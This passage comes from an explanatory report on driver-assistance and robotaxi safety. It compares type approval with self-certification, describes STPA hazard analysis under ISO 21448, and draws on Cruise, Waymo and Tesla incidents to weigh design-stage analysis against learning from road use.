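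Europe and China also require type approval, so an authority must approve a model before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA usually acts after a problem appears. United Nations Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, applies type approval to partial automation in Europe and elsewhere. It requires driver monitoring and makes manufacturers report safety-critical events to the authority. The European Union has also required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

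China tightened control of software updates in February 2025. Its industry ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard for partial automation that September, less than six months after the Xiaomi crash in Anhui.

Approval before sale can in principle keep a known weakness off the road, but only if the rules cover that weakness. China's approval process allowed Xiaomi to sell the SU7, whose emergency braking did not respond to barriers. The newer rules have not been in force long enough to show whether they reduce crashes.

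System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards at the design stage, and ISO 21448 suggests it as one way to identify triggering conditions. Engineers list the losses and hazards they want to avoid, then draw a diagram of what controls what. They consider what would happen if each command were missing, wrong, too early or late, or too long or short. They write scenarios from the dangerous cases and look for conditions on the road that could cause them.

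In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) applied STPA to a driverless car that comes too close to a pedestrian. They warn that STPA does not supply the initial list of hazards, so if engineers forget one kind of dangerous behaviour, they will also leave out every scenario that depends on it.

Graubohm and colleagues considered two behaviours in their example: the car does not brake to a stop for a pedestrian in its lane, or it leaves its lane towards a pedestrian nearby. Seven months after they published the paper, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco stopped after hitting a woman and then drove on with her underneath. Neither behaviour covers that second movement. They also chose not to analyse mistakes by remote operators, although they called remote operation an important source of hazards.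 In January 2026 a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus because a remote assistant had given it the wrong answer.

The omissions matter little because this is a demonstration, not a developer's full safety analysis. The method still seems useful because it requires engineers to examine the car's commands as well as the weather and the road. However, there is no public evidence that a developer using it has had fewer repeat crashes.

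### The argument for learning on the road

Developers can reply that no desk analysis will ever be complete and that only driving reveals what is missing. This is a good argument for some conditions. Developers would probably not have predicted the pickup that two Waymo cars hit, which was being towed backwards at an angle with its wheels turned. Waymo corrected the software across its fleet within about a month of the collisions. The ISO 21448 clause on monitoring cars in use reflects the same point.

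The argument is much weaker for conditions that developers already knew about. Tesla had seven years of road experience after the Williston crash before another of its cars on Autopilot hit a crossing lorry, in Virginia in July 2023. NHTSA inspected the car and the site and concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the lorry in time.

Road use also reveals false alarms more readily than missed vehicles. Drivers notice when a car brakes for nothing, and thousands complained to Tesla. When a car fails to react to a stopped vehicle, an attentive driver brakes and may never know that the car would not have. In the illustration above, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 produces 50 needless brakings for every missed car. A developer who mainly follows complaints will keep reducing false alarms, even after this makes the system miss too many cars.

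Developers could correct for this by recording each time a driver brakes hard for something the software has not identified as a hazard. In 2016, Tesla described comparing the software with the driver to find false alarms. Developers can use the same comparison to find missed hazards without waiting for a crash.
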